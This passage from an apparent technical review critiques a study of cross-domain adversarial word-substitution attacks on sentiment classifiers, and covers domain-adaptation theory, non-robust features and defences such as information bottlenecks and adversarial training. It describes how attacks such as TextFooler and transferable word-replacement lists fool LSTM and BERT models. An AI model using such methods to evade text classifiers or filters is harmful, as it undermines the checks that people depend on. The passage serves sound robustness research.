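Much of the result therefore looks like ordinary domain shift plus ordinary adversarial transfer. If the two losses add up, the accuracy on edited magazine reviews should be 0.745 − 0.355 = 0.390, and Datta measured 0.395. Across all nine cross-domain pairs, the measured accuracy is never more than 0.008 below the accuracy predicted this way, and for DVD reviews given to the book classifier it is 0.130 above. As Datta says, the two problems together reduce accuracy more than either does alone, but there is no sign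 that they make each other worse.

All nine cross-domain accuracies after editing are below 0.5, the score for guessing. Accuracies clearly below 0.5 suggest that the edits push the classifier towards the wrong answer, since edits that only made the text strange would move accuracy towards 0.5.

### How far to trust the subtraction

Datta measured accuracy before editing on the attack domain's whole test set, but accuracy after editing only on the reviews that the substitute had classified correctly. Those reviews are probably easier, so the attacked classifier's accuracy on them before editing may have been higher than the table suggests.

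This matters little for magazine reviews, because the magazine classifier is right on 96 per cent of its test reviews and an equally accurate substitute would discard only 4 per cent. The book classifier's unedited accuracy on the remaining reviews must then be between 0.734 (if it got all the discarded ones right) and 0.776 (if it got them all wrong), so editing lowered its accuracy by between 0.339 and 0.381. The own-domain figure is less certain. A book substitute with an accuracy of 0.880 would discard 12 per cent of the reviews, and by the same reasoning editing would have lowered accuracy by between 0.339 and 0.475. The near-match between 0.350 and 0.355 could be partly luck.

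A more serious problem is that some edits may have changed the correct label. In one of the four examples Datta prints, a workout DVD described as "very good" becomes "awfully okay", and the classifier's confidence that the review is positive falls from 0.647 to 0.258. A human reader would also become less confident. In another, a child who "seemed a little intimidated" by some toys becomes one who "hoped a modest harassed by the toy", which has no clear meaning. A third example is labeled positive, although the quoted sentences complain about a product that a pregnant customer had to strap to her belly. The classifier classified them as positive before the edit and negative after it, and someone who read only those sentences might agree with the second prediction.

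Replacing the same number of words at random would be a useful control. Random changes barely affected accuracy in the test by Kuleshov and colleagues, but they replaced only about 10 per cent of the words. With up to 40 per cent replaced, randomness alone might account for a substantial part of the accuracy lost to editing. Datta also says that the choice of attack algorithm would not affect the result, but the experiments used only one.

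### Do similar domains make stronger attacks?

Datta reports that attacks from more similar domains did more damage, and measures similarity in two ways. Shared vocabulary is the overlap between the unique words of the two domains. Transfer loss is the extra error a classifier makes on another domain:

transfer loss = error on the attack domain − error on the training domain

A low transfer loss means the domains are similar. Transfer loss should equal the "loss from domain" column above, because the difference between two errors is the same as the difference between the two accuracies. For the book classifier and magazine reviews, it should be 0.255 − 0.120 = 0.135, but the paper gives 0.000.

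| Classifier | Attack domain | Shared vocabulary | Printed transfer loss | Transfer loss implied by the accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Books** | Magazines | 0.455 | 0.000 | 0.135 |
| | Baby products | 0.381 | 0.017 | 0.154 |
| | DVDs | 0.255 | 0.071 | 0.234 |
| **Magazines** | Baby products | 0.381 | 0.010 | 0.287 |
| | DVDs | 0.345 | 0.022 | 0.297 |
| | Books | 0.260 | 0.079 | 0.221 |
| **Baby products** | DVDs | 0.255 | 0.050 | 0.238 |
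| | Books | 0.270 | 0.066 | 0.266 |
| | Magazines | 0.260 | 0.069 | 0.225 |

None of the nine printed values matches the value implied by the accuracies, and the differences change how the domains rank. Books are the domain least similar to magazines according to the printed values, but the most similar according to the implied ones.

The shared vocabulary figures are also puzzling. The overlap between books and magazines is 0.455 when the book classifier is under attack and 0.260 when the magazine classifier is. Dividing the number of shared words by the size of one domain's vocabulary could produce this asymmetry, but no single set of vocabulary sizes fits all three pairs that appear in both directions.

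The paper reports the attack results twice, and the two versions differ. In the main results, baby-product reviews reduce the magazine classifier's accuracy to 0.343 and book reviews reduce it to 0.381. In the results for defences, these two numbers are swapped, and the accompanying text matches this second version. The baby-product classifier's results for DVDs and books are similarly swapped.

These discrepancies matter because the similarity claim depends on small differences. Each of the three classifiers has three pairs of attack domains, which gives nine comparisons. If the claim is right, the more similar domain in each pair should leave the classifier with lower accuracy. The table shows how often it does.

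| | Printed transfer loss | Implied transfer loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracies from the main results** | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| **Accuracies from the defence results** | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Chance would give four or five. Accuracies based on about 400 reviews also have a margin of error of roughly ±0.05, which is larger than most of the differences being compared.

Datta also reports results for books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware. The attacked model is always an LSTM, and the substitute is one of five types of model. Barnes and colleagues trained linear classifiers that independently indicate which of these domains are close. The next table compares their results with the damage from Datta's attacks, averaged over the five substitutes.

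| Attacked classifier | Attack domains, most to least similar | Average accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Books** | DVDs, kitchenware, electronics | 0.401, 0.365, 0.396 |
| **DVDs** | Books, kitchenware, electronics | 0.422, 0.391, 0.380 |
| **Electronics** | Kitchenware, DVDs, books | 0.400, 0.410, 0.425 |

Only the electronics classifier follows the predicted pattern. For books and DVDs, the closest domain produced the weakest attack. The results show that attacks from several review domains work about equally well, but they don't establish that domain similarity makes an attack stronger.

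### The Ben-David bound

Datta's explanation starts from a theorem about domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked how badly a classifier can do on a new domain given how well it does on its training domain. For any classifier h in a family H, such as all linear classifiers, they proved that

e_new(h) ≤ e_train(h) + ½d + λ

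- e_new(h) and e_train(h) are the classifier's error rates in the new domain and the training domain.
- d is the domain divergence. Take two classifiers h and h′ from the family and find how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of classifiers can produce: d = 2 max |P_train(h ≠ h′) − P_new(h ≠ h′)|.
- λ is the joint error. It is the sum of the two error rates of whichever single classifier in the family does best on both domains together.

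Suppose two classifiers are identical except that only one gives weight to the word "sturdy". They might disagree on 2 per cent of book reviews, where the word is rare, and on 20 per cent of kitchenware reviews. The gap is 0.18, so the divergence is at least 0.36. A word like "chapter" can increase the divergence in the same way, even though it does not indicate sentiment, because the family includes classifiers that give it weight. Calculating the divergence requires no labels.

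The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves the joint error.

1. If h is wrong about a text in the new domain, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So e_new(h) ≤ e_new(h*) + P_new(h ≠ h*).
2. By the definition of divergence, the rate of disagreement can't change much between domains: P_new(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_train(h ≠ h*) + ½d.
3. In the training domain, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong: P_train(h ≠ h*) ≤ e_train(h) + e_train(h*).

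Combining the three gives the bound, since e_train(h*) + e_new(h*) = λ. When the divergence is estimated from a sample, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as the sample grows.

Ben-David and colleagues also describe a practical way to estimate a simpler version of the divergence, which is to train a classifier on an equal mix of texts from both domains to tell which domain each text came from. If its error rate is r, the estimate is 2(1 − 2r). This is 0 when the classifier can only guess (r = 0.5) and 2, the maximum, when it is always right. Book reviews are easy to tell from blender reviews, so their divergence is probably close to 2. The theorem's bound on the error rate includes half the divergence, which here is about 1, so the bound rules out almost nothing. For these domains, the theorem is more useful for listing what can go wrong than for predicting error rates.

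*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that the joint error, unlike the divergence, depends on the true labels, and that the divergence between the same two domains can vary with the family of classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if even the best shared classifier has a high joint error, making the domains look alike can't guarantee a low error in the new one.

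### From the bound to domain-variant features

Datta treats the edited reviews as the new domain and rearranges the bound:

½d + λ ≥ e_new(h) − e_train(h)

(Datta's version leaves out both the ½ and the 2 in the definition of d, which cancel.) For the book classifier and edited magazine reviews, the right-hand side is 0.605 − 0.120 = 0.485. This part of the argument validly shows that if the joint error is small, the divergence must be large, so the edited reviews must differ considerably from the training data in ways the classifier family can detect.

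Datta argues that the attack transfers between domains because of domain-variant features. The attack begins with reviews that the substitute classified correctly, and Datta infers that the edits changed class-independent features instead of removing evidence about the class. The book classifier then has too few features that are both class-dependent and domain-invariant. Datta also suggests that the edited reviews fall in low-density regions, where they resemble few training examples.

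The joint error condition requires a single classifier that handles both ordinary book reviews and edited magazine reviews well, and such a classifier may not exist. If a review edited to say "awfully okay" keeps the label "positive", or an edit makes a sentence meaningless, no reasonable classifier can get the edited reviews right without making mistakes elsewhere. Some of the 0.485 would then belong to the joint error, λ, and a change in the divergence would not be needed to explain that part.

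Even if the divergence is high, the change of domain may not be the cause. The book classifier's error is 0.475 on edited book reviews, which come from its own domain. The same calculation gives 0.475 − 0.120 = 0.355, so editing alone can account for nearly three quarters of the 0.485.

The claim that attacks involve domain-variant features is informative only if those features already differed between domains, such as book and magazine reviews, before anyone edited the text. If edited book reviews also counted as a new domain, because the attack changes how often certain words occur, the claim would be almost true by definition. For example, an attack that always replaced "excellent" with "splendiferous" would make "excellent" domain-variant, because the word would be common in ordinary reviews and absent from edited ones. Any feature an attacker changed often enough would count as domain-variant,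 so finding that attacks involve such features wouldn't explain what makes a classifier vulnerable.

The inference about class-independent features has a simpler flaw. A classifier's correct prediction before the edit doesn't show which words the edit changed. The attack follows the gradient of the substitute's error, which is likely to be steep for words that express an opinion. "Very good" is strongly class-dependent, and it is one of the phrases that changed in Datta's own examples.

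Finally, under this explanation, differences between domains cause the errors, so attacks from less similar domains should work better, but Datta reports the opposite.

### The substitute as a stand-in

The appendix to *Learn2Weight* addresses this last problem. A substitute trained on a similar domain ends up with weights close to those of the attacked classifier, so its gradients are a good guide to which edits will fool that classifier. With a very different domain, Datta argues, the attacked classifier's answers become close to random. With two classes, random answers are right half the time, whereas an attack built on a similar domain can push accuracy below half. With a very large number of classes, random answers would almost always be wrong, and Datta expects attacks from a dissimilar domain to reduce accuracy more.

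The appendix includes a theorem that a similar domain does more damage than a dissimilar one if |Y| < 1/ρ, where |Y| is the number of classes and ρ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class after the attack. With two classes, ρ must be below one half, so the attack has to make the wrong answer more likely than the right one. The theorem therefore mostly restates the condition that the attack works. Its other assumption, that a dissimilar domain produces random answers, doesn't fit the product reviews. The book classifier classified 64.6 per cent of the unedited DVD reviews correctly, even though DVDs were the domain least similar to books.

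The basic idea about substitutes is still plausible. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) reports that attacks transfer better when the substitute more accurately learns the attacked model's decision boundary (the line between the inputs it puts in each class). In its example, two simple classifiers trained on separate sets of handwritten 3s and 7s learn similar weights, so similar edits fool both.

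But this explanation differs from the one based on domain-variant features, because it attributes the attack's success to what the two domains have in common. If an edit that fools the magazine classifier also fools the book classifier because the two have learned similar weights, then both rely on the relevant features in much the same way, and those features are likely to be close to domain-invariant between magazines and books. They might still be domain-variant over a wider set of domains. For instance, Amazon customers may share habits of phrasing that people elsewhere don't.

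Datta's experiment can't show how much each explanation contributes, because the substitute and the edited reviews always come from the same domain. For the book classifier, the results therefore cover only two of the four possible combinations of substitute domain and review domain.

| | Edited book reviews | Edited magazine reviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Substitute trained on books** | 0.525 | not reported |
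| **Substitute trained on magazines** | not reported | 0.395 |

The bottom-left cell would show whether a magazine substitute can find edits that work on book reviews, without an unfamiliar domain also lowering the accuracy. This setup is also closer to what a real attacker would want, since few people submit magazine reviews to a system for book reviews. The top-right cell would show how far the book classifier's accuracy falls on magazine reviews when the attacker has the best possible substitute.

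### Transfer between classifiers in other studies

Other experiments give an idea of how much transfer to expect. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained 63 models on news articles and on film reviews. They made adversarial examples against each model by replacing words with synonyms, then tested 500 successful ones on the other models. For one attack on the news articles, the table shows how often examples made against one type of model fooled another.

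| Examples made against | Fooled LSTMs | Fooled convolutional networks | Fooled BERT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTMs** | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| **Convolutional networks** | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| **BERT models** | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Datta attacked the book classifier, an LSTM, with examples built on another LSTM in the same domain, which raised its error rate to 47.5 per cent. That is close to the 44.8 per cent here, although the tasks and attacks differ. The similarity is consistent with the view that the editing loss is ordinary adversarial transfer.

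Another comparison fits the argument in Datta's appendix less well. Yuan and colleagues found that LSTMs were the most effective substitutes for attacking other LSTMs, as one would expect if a closer substitute is better. In Datta's results, however, the attacked LSTM kept an average accuracy of 0.392 when the substitute was also an LSTM, 0.369 when it was BERT and 0.350 when it was a convolutional network, so the less similar substitutes produced slightly better attacks.

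Yuan and colleagues also found that the BERT models were much harder to fool with examples made against other types of model. They suggest that BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few has less effect. Datta always attacked an LSTM when comparing substitutes, so those results may exaggerate how well the attack would work on a pretrained model. How a model splits text into units mattered even more than its architecture. Examples made against models that read whole words often failed on models that read single characters.

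All 63 models learned from the same training data for each task, so the study doesn't test transfer between domains, but part of it suggests how such a test might turn out. Yuan and colleagues turned their attacks into a list of word replacements that anyone can apply without querying the attacked model. With at most 30 per cent of the words changed, the list fooled the models on 69.0 per cent of news articles and 87.7 per cent of film reviews. A direct attack succeeded on 69.1 per cent of the articles, using about 176 queries each, and 92.0 per cent of the reviews, using about 98 each. A cruder list based only on the PMI between words and labels succeeded on 39.6 per cent of the articles and 79.0 per cent of the reviews.

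Some of these replacements exploit chance patterns in the training data. Changing "toilet" to "bathroom" makes a negative film review look more positive to the classifier because "toilet" appeared only in negative reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones. There is no reason to expect the same pattern in reviews of kitchen appliances. Another replacement, changing "average" to "mediocre" in a positive review, would probably work in almost any domain, but mainly because it makes the review less positive.

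In Datta's data, the editing loss averages 0.334 when the attack comes from the classifier's own domain and 0.297 when it comes from another. For the baby-product classifier, it doesn't shrink at all. The loss should shrink more than this if accidental, domain-specific cues like "toilet" caused most of it. This suggests that most of the damage comes from something the domains share, which could be opinion words that both classifiers rely on or simply the effect of replacing so much of the text.

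Earlier work generally found that attacks lose more of their strength than this. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) concludes that text attacks become drastically less effective on a different model or dataset. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), triggers made against an LSTM trained on one collection of film reviews lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on another by 18 to 34 per cent. The triggers add words to a review instead of replacing them, so the original opinion stays in the text. But both collections are about films, so the change of domain was slight.

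### Replacement words from outside the domain

An attack's replacement words can also come from another domain. *Towards Semantics- and Domain-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an existing attack that uses a language model to generate replacements. The attack changed "the performances are immaculate" in a film review to "the finances are immaculate". The sentence is still grammatical but no longer sounds like a film review.

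If unfamiliar words fool a classifier, an attack that avoids them should succeed less often. Zhang and colleagues gave the attack's language model extra training on film reviews, so that it would suggest words that belong in them, and attacked a BERT-based film-review classifier. The success rate was 56.4 per cent before the extra training and 56.7 per cent after it. The edited sentences became more natural, with their naturalness score rising from 0.164 to 0.181. Extra training on an unrelated dataset gave a success rate of 57.1 per cent and less natural sentences.

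Words from outside the domain therefore made the edits easier for people to spot without making them noticeably better at fooling the classifier. However, the test didn't count how many out-of-domain words remained, and it covered only the words an attack inserts, while the words it removes may matter more. Zhang and colleagues also warn against training the language model on the attacked classifier's own training data, because the edited sentences would then resemble that data too closely and fool the classifier less often. That would support Datta's point about low-density regions, but they report no figures for this effect.

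Their complete attack, which also trains the language model to tell synonyms from antonyms, was much less successful when its examples were transferred to a different model. Examples made against BERT fooled a bidirectional LSTM (one that reads text in both directions) between 18.6 and 41.9 per cent of the time on three datasets. When the attack could query the LSTM itself, it succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time on all five datasets tested.

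## Are domain-variant features the same as non-robust features?

Domain-variant and non-robust features are different, though some features are both. A feature is non-robust if an attacker can reverse it with an edit that keeps the text's meaning. It is domain-variant if its frequency or its relation to the label changes from one kind of text to another. Defensive training that removes non-robust features can leave domain-variant ones in place, or even make a classifier rely on them more.

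### Features that predict well but are easy to reverse

The idea of a non-robust feature comes from research on images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples arise because classifiers use features that really do predict the label but that people don't notice. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a faint pattern of pixels that predicts "dog" can get as much weight as a dog's ears. Many researchers had previously treated adversarial examples as flukes caused by too little training data or by the geometry of high-dimensional inputs.

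Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one.

- A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero.
- It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the most damaging edit δ that the attacker is allowed to make: E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero.
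- It is useful but non-robust if it passes the first test and the attacker can push the second average below zero.

Suppose a feature is +1 for half of all reviews and −1 for the other half, and matches the label in 80 per cent of them. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an attacker can flip it in a quarter of the matching reviews, it matches in 60 per cent and the average falls to 0.2, which is still positive, so the feature is robustly useful. If the attacker can flip it in three quarters of the matching reviews, it matches in only 20 per cent and the average is −0.6, so it now usually points to the wrong label.

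Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training image they picked a class at random and changed the pixels very slightly until the classifier gave that class as its answer.
3. They relabelled the image with the new class. To a person, the result might be a picture of a dog labelled "cat".
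4. They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new classifier was right 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for training on the original images. In a stricter version, all images of one class got the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from ears and tails would have done worse than guessing on the test photographs. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The tiny pixel changes must therefore have contained patterns that help classify unaltered images.

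The same account offers an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, since classifiers trained on similar data should find the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the stricter set of mislabelled images. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made against the original classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept that attacks can have other causes, and mention adversarial examples that another researcher built without using such patterns.

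Each of these classifiers was trained and tested on images from the same collection, so the experiment shows that non-robust features predict the label within a domain, but not whether they also do so in other domains. Li and colleagues cite it for their claim that white-box attacks tend to alter biased features, but it doesn't support that claim directly because it doesn't test whether the non-robust features are irrelevant outside CIFAR-10.

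Words with chance associations don't fit the definition either. If "definitely" got its weight by chance, it isn't useful for classifying new reviews. An attacker can exploit that weight, but the weight is an error in the classifier, not a predictive feature of the text.

### How the two distinctions combine

Robustness concerns how a feature behaves when the text is changed within one domain, whereas domain-invariance concerns how it behaves across domains when no text is edited. A feature can have either property without the other. The examples in the table assume an attacker who may replace a limited share of the words with near-synonyms.

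| | Domain-invariant | Domain-variant |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | The word "excellent" | The word "well-written" |
| **Hard to reverse** | The balance of praise and complaint across a long review | The topic of a review |

Replacing either word in the top row with a rare synonym may be enough to reverse its effect on the classifier. The balance of praise and complaint is much harder to reverse, because doing so would usually change the correct label as well.

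The topic of a review is also hard to reverse, but it is domain-variant. Suppose 80 per cent of the documentary reviews in a film collection are positive, and a classifier learns to treat the topic as evidence of a positive review. A long review of a documentary about glaciers mentions ice, the narrator and the camera crew throughout, so changing a few words to synonyms won't hide its topic. But in a collection of reviews by schoolchildren who had to watch the films in class, most documentary reviews might be negative. The classifier would then make many mistakes even without an attacker.

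Whether a feature is non-robust depends on which edits the attacker can make. Against Pal and Tople's fake-news detector, for example, an attacker could change an article's length by deleting sentences but not by swapping words. Whether a feature is domain-variant depends on which domains are considered.

Some defences make a feature robust without making it domain-invariant. If a classifier learns to treat "well-written", "nicely written" and "beautifully written" as the same feature, an attacker can no longer change its prediction by swapping one for another. The combined feature is still domain-variant, because it is of no use for classifying reviews of blenders.

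### The information-bottleneck defence

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, applied the idea of non-robust features to text. They added a layer between BERT and the final classifier that lets only a limited amount of information through. BERT turns the text X into a long list of numbers, and the new layer turns that into a shorter list T of 100 or 200 numbers. The classifier predicts the label Y from T alone. The aim is to minimise

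L_IB = −I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T)

Here I(A; B) is mutual information, the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. The first term rewards the layer for keeping information about the label. The second, weighted by β, penalizes it for keeping any information about the text, relevant or not.

Neither term is easy to calculate, so the training uses substitutes. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error, replaces the first. For the second, the layer produces a probability distribution over T for each text instead of a single list of numbers. If that distribution were the same for every text, T would carry no information about which text it came from. The training therefore penalises the distance between each text's distribution P(T|X) and a normal distribution Q(T):

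L = L_CE + β · D_KL[P(T|X) ‖ Q(T)]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Its average is never smaller than I(X; T), so lowering that average limits how much information T can carry about X.

In effect, the layer keeps a feature only if it prevents enough errors to justify the information needed to track it. Tracking "perhaps" takes some information, as tracking "terrible" does, but prevents far fewer errors. The layer should discard features that carry little information about the label in the training data, along with features that duplicate what it already keeps.

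Zhang and colleagues tested the layer on SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews), AG News (news items in four topics) and IMDB (long film reviews). One of their attacks was TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn to find the ones that most affect the classifier's output, then replaces those with words of similar meaning. They allowed it to change at most 15 per cent of the words. The figures are percentages of texts classified correctly, and the last column gives the best result from five other defences.

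| Dataset | Clean, BERT | Clean, with the layer | Attacked, BERT | Attacked, with the layer | Attacked, best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | 93.2 | 93.3 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 34.6 |
| **AG News** | 94.5 | 94.2 | 9.1 | 68.6 | 65.0 |
| **IMDB** | 91.5 | 91.5 | 0.8 | 52.2 | 48.2 |

The improvement over plain BERT is very large, and clean accuracy barely falls. The lead over the other defences is only three or four points, and on IMDB, where the attack covered 200 reviews, the margin of error is about seven points. Against BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest replacements, two other defences did better on AG News and one on IMDB. With no limit on the number of words changed, accuracy on SST-2 fell to 21.1 per cent with the layer and 5.6 per cent for plain BERT.

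The layer can discard too much information. Accuracy under attack first rose and then fell as Zhang and colleagues increased β or shortened T. They suggest that a very narrow bottleneck also removes information the task needs.

The method gives no particular reason to think that the discarded features were domain-variant. The loss depends on texts and labels from a single dataset, so a feature that predicts the label there is worth keeping even if it would be useless elsewhere. The documentary topic could pass through the bottleneck for that reason. The word "the" is about as domain-invariant as a word can be, yet it should be among the first features discarded.

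Zhang and colleagues' examples even count slightly against equating domain-variant features with non-robust ones. In one sentence, plain BERT gave weight to "perhaps" and "the", while the defended classifier concentrated on "joyless". In another, the defended classifier picked out "slipshod". A film critic might use either word, but "joyless" would rarely appear in a review of a kitchen appliance. In these cases the layer seems to have kept domain-variant words that express an opinion and ignored words that occur everywhere.

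They also measured how much each classifier relied on opinion words by blanking out one word at a time and recording how far the probability of the correct label fell. On attacked sentences, the share of this effect due to words that matched the sentence's sentiment was −7.9 per cent for plain BERT and 4.6 per cent for BERT with the layer. However, this measure tends to rise whenever a classifier gets more sentences right, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it is weak evidence about why the layer works.

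They tested every classifier on the dataset it was trained on. A direct test of whether the layer removes domain-variant features would be to train the classifier on one domain and measure its clean accuracy on another, with and without the layer. It would also measure how well a second classifier could predict a text's domain from T. If the layer removed these features, accuracy should fall less in the new domain, and the domain should be harder to predict.

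### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

Several of the rival defences use adversarial training. At each step, this method changes the training examples in whatever way most increases the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on them with their original labels. If adversarial vulnerability came mainly from spurious features, adversarial training should make a classifier rely on those features less and do better in new domains.

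Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that it can do the reverse. They analyse a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The core features determine the answer. The spurious ones are correlated with the core features but add nothing once those are known. If the model's weights are θ and the attacker has a budget ε, the worst squared error the attacker can cause is

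(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

The first part is the ordinary error. The second, ε‖θ‖_q, is the most an attacker can move the prediction, which depends on how the attack budget is measured. If a core feature and a spurious feature are nearly identical in the training data, the model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each and make almost the same predictions.

| What the budget limits | Damage, all weight on the core feature | Damage, weight split evenly |
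|---|---|---|
| **The sum of all changes (ℓ1)** | ε | 0.5ε |
| **The overall length of the change (ℓ2)** | ε | 0.71ε |
| **The largest change to any one feature (ℓ∞)** | ε | ε |

Under the first two limits, the model is safer if it also uses the spurious feature, because the attacker must spread the budget over more features. Under the third, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so splitting the weight doesn't help unless the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, it needs only a third of the weight to make the same contribution, and the damage falls to about 0.67ε.

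Word-substitution attacks are more like the ℓ1 case than the ℓ∞ case, because a limit on the number of edits forces the attacker to choose a few important words. By analogy, spreading a text classifier's weight over many words, including domain-variant ones, could make it more robust. In the invented book-review example, "novel" gave some reviews enough margin that their classification stayed the same without "good".

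The more recent *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) adds conditions. It considers a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious one that agrees with probability ζ. Simple arithmetic in this set-up shows why the result can go either way. If the core feature averages μ₁ in the direction of the label and the spurious feature has strength μ₂, the spurious feature averages only (2ζ − 1)μ₂ in that direction. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts ε from both averages.

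| | Core feature | Spurious feature | Spurious ÷ core |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1, ζ = 0.7, no attack** | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **The same, ε = 0.3** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| **μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2, ζ = 0.95, no attack** | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **The same, ε = 0.3** | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

In the first case, the attack nearly removes the spurious signal, so training on attacked data should shift the classifier towards the core feature. In the second, the spurious feature is strong enough to survive the attack and becomes relatively more useful to the classifier. Similarly, Wang and colleagues report that training on ℓ∞-perturbed data made classifiers more reliable on shifted data when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, this training helped only if the core feature was easier to learn. Their theory covers a simplified procedure in which one classifier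 generates all the perturbations and a second trains on them, but experiments with standard adversarial training gave consistent results. All the data were synthetic.

### Results on images

Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers, ten trained with ℓ2 limits and ten with ℓ∞ limits. One test used pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds and measured how much accuracy dropped when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. The drop was larger than for ordinary classifiers in nine of the ten ℓ2 models, but in only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. For one ℓ2 model, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9 per cent of its original value, compared with 9.7 per cent for the ordinary version.

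They found similar results with Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95 per cent of the training images show water birds over water or land birds over land. Putting the birds over the wrong background hurt all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models more than it hurt the ordinary ones. The evidence is therefore strong for ℓ2 training and rather weak for ℓ∞ training, as their theory suggests.

In another experiment they slightly tinted the training and test images, mostly red for five of the CIFAR-10 classes and mostly green for the other five. The more closely the tint matched the class, the more accurate the classifier was under attack. The tint is a spurious feature, like the documentary topic in the text example, but small changes to the pixels can't easily reverse it, so removing it would have made the classifier easier to fool.

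Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They prove that if small changes to the training inputs barely affect a model's error, the model will also do well on any new distribution close enough to the training one. Two distributions are close if moving each input only a short distance can turn one into the other. They note that the guarantee is uninformative for distant distributions, such as in a shift from photographs to cartoons.

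Their image tests used the original photographs with noise, blur and other distortions added. On the distorted version of CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 57.8 per cent to 71.0 per cent with ℓ2 limits and 73.8 per cent with ℓ∞ limits. But on foggy images it lowered accuracy from 67.0 per cent to 51.1 per cent with ℓ2 limits and 41.0 per cent with ℓ∞ limits.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of test. Blurring a photograph of a water bird leaves the water in the background, so a classifier that relies on backgrounds can still use it. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training did extra harm on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, but not on distorted versions of the original images. The two teams still partly disagree about distorted ImageNet photographs. Yi and colleagues report that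 adversarial training raised accuracy on them from 15.0 to as much as 36.3 per cent, whereas Moayeri and colleagues found that accuracy on such images simply tracked accuracy on clean ones.

### Results on text

Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on one kind of text and tested it on another. For sentiment, the two kinds were SST-2 and IMDB. For inference, they trained it on transcribed telephone calls and tested it on letters and face-to-face conversations. The figures are the percentages of examples classified correctly in the new domain.

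| Trained on | Tested on | Standard training | Adversarial, ℓ2 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | IMDB | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
| **IMDB** | SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
| **Telephone calls** | Letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
| **Telephone calls** | Face-to-face | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |

The gains are consistent but small, between one and about two points. Results were mixed on a third task, rating how similar two sentences are. The correlation with human ratings rose from 62.1 to as much as 67.7 for models trained on news headlines and tested on another news source, but fell slightly for models trained on video captions and tested on image captions.

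These tests may involve little of the kind of change that concerns Moayeri and colleagues. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews, so a word like "Spielberg" could indicate a positive review in both. Moving from book reviews to kitchenware reviews would be a harder test.

It is also unclear how robust these text classifiers were to real edits, because the training moved the words' vectors by small amounts and never replaced one word with another. When Zhang and colleagues tested FreeLB, a defence of the same kind, against TextFooler, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.8 to 38.3 per cent on IMDB, but only from 9.1 to 13.6 per cent on AG News. Better accuracy in a new domain therefore doesn't imply much resistance to word swaps.

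In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured both properties in the same classifiers. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on SNLI in five ways. The new test sets include HANS, a set of artificial sentence pairs designed to defeat classifiers that rely on word overlap. The edited pairs are SNLI test pairs with automatic changes such as swapped characters and synonyms. The last column is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the edited pairs.

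| Training data or method | Clean accuracy | New test sets | Edited pairs | Loss from editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SNLI only** | 89.6 | 61.74 | 79.65 | 9.95 |
| **SNLI and a second dataset** | 87.8 | 63.30 | 80.00 | 7.80 |
| **SNLI with altered copies** | 87.2 | 63.14 | 79.97 | 7.23 |
| **SNLI with a correction for known biases** | 81.8 | 63.37 | 80.07 | 1.73 |
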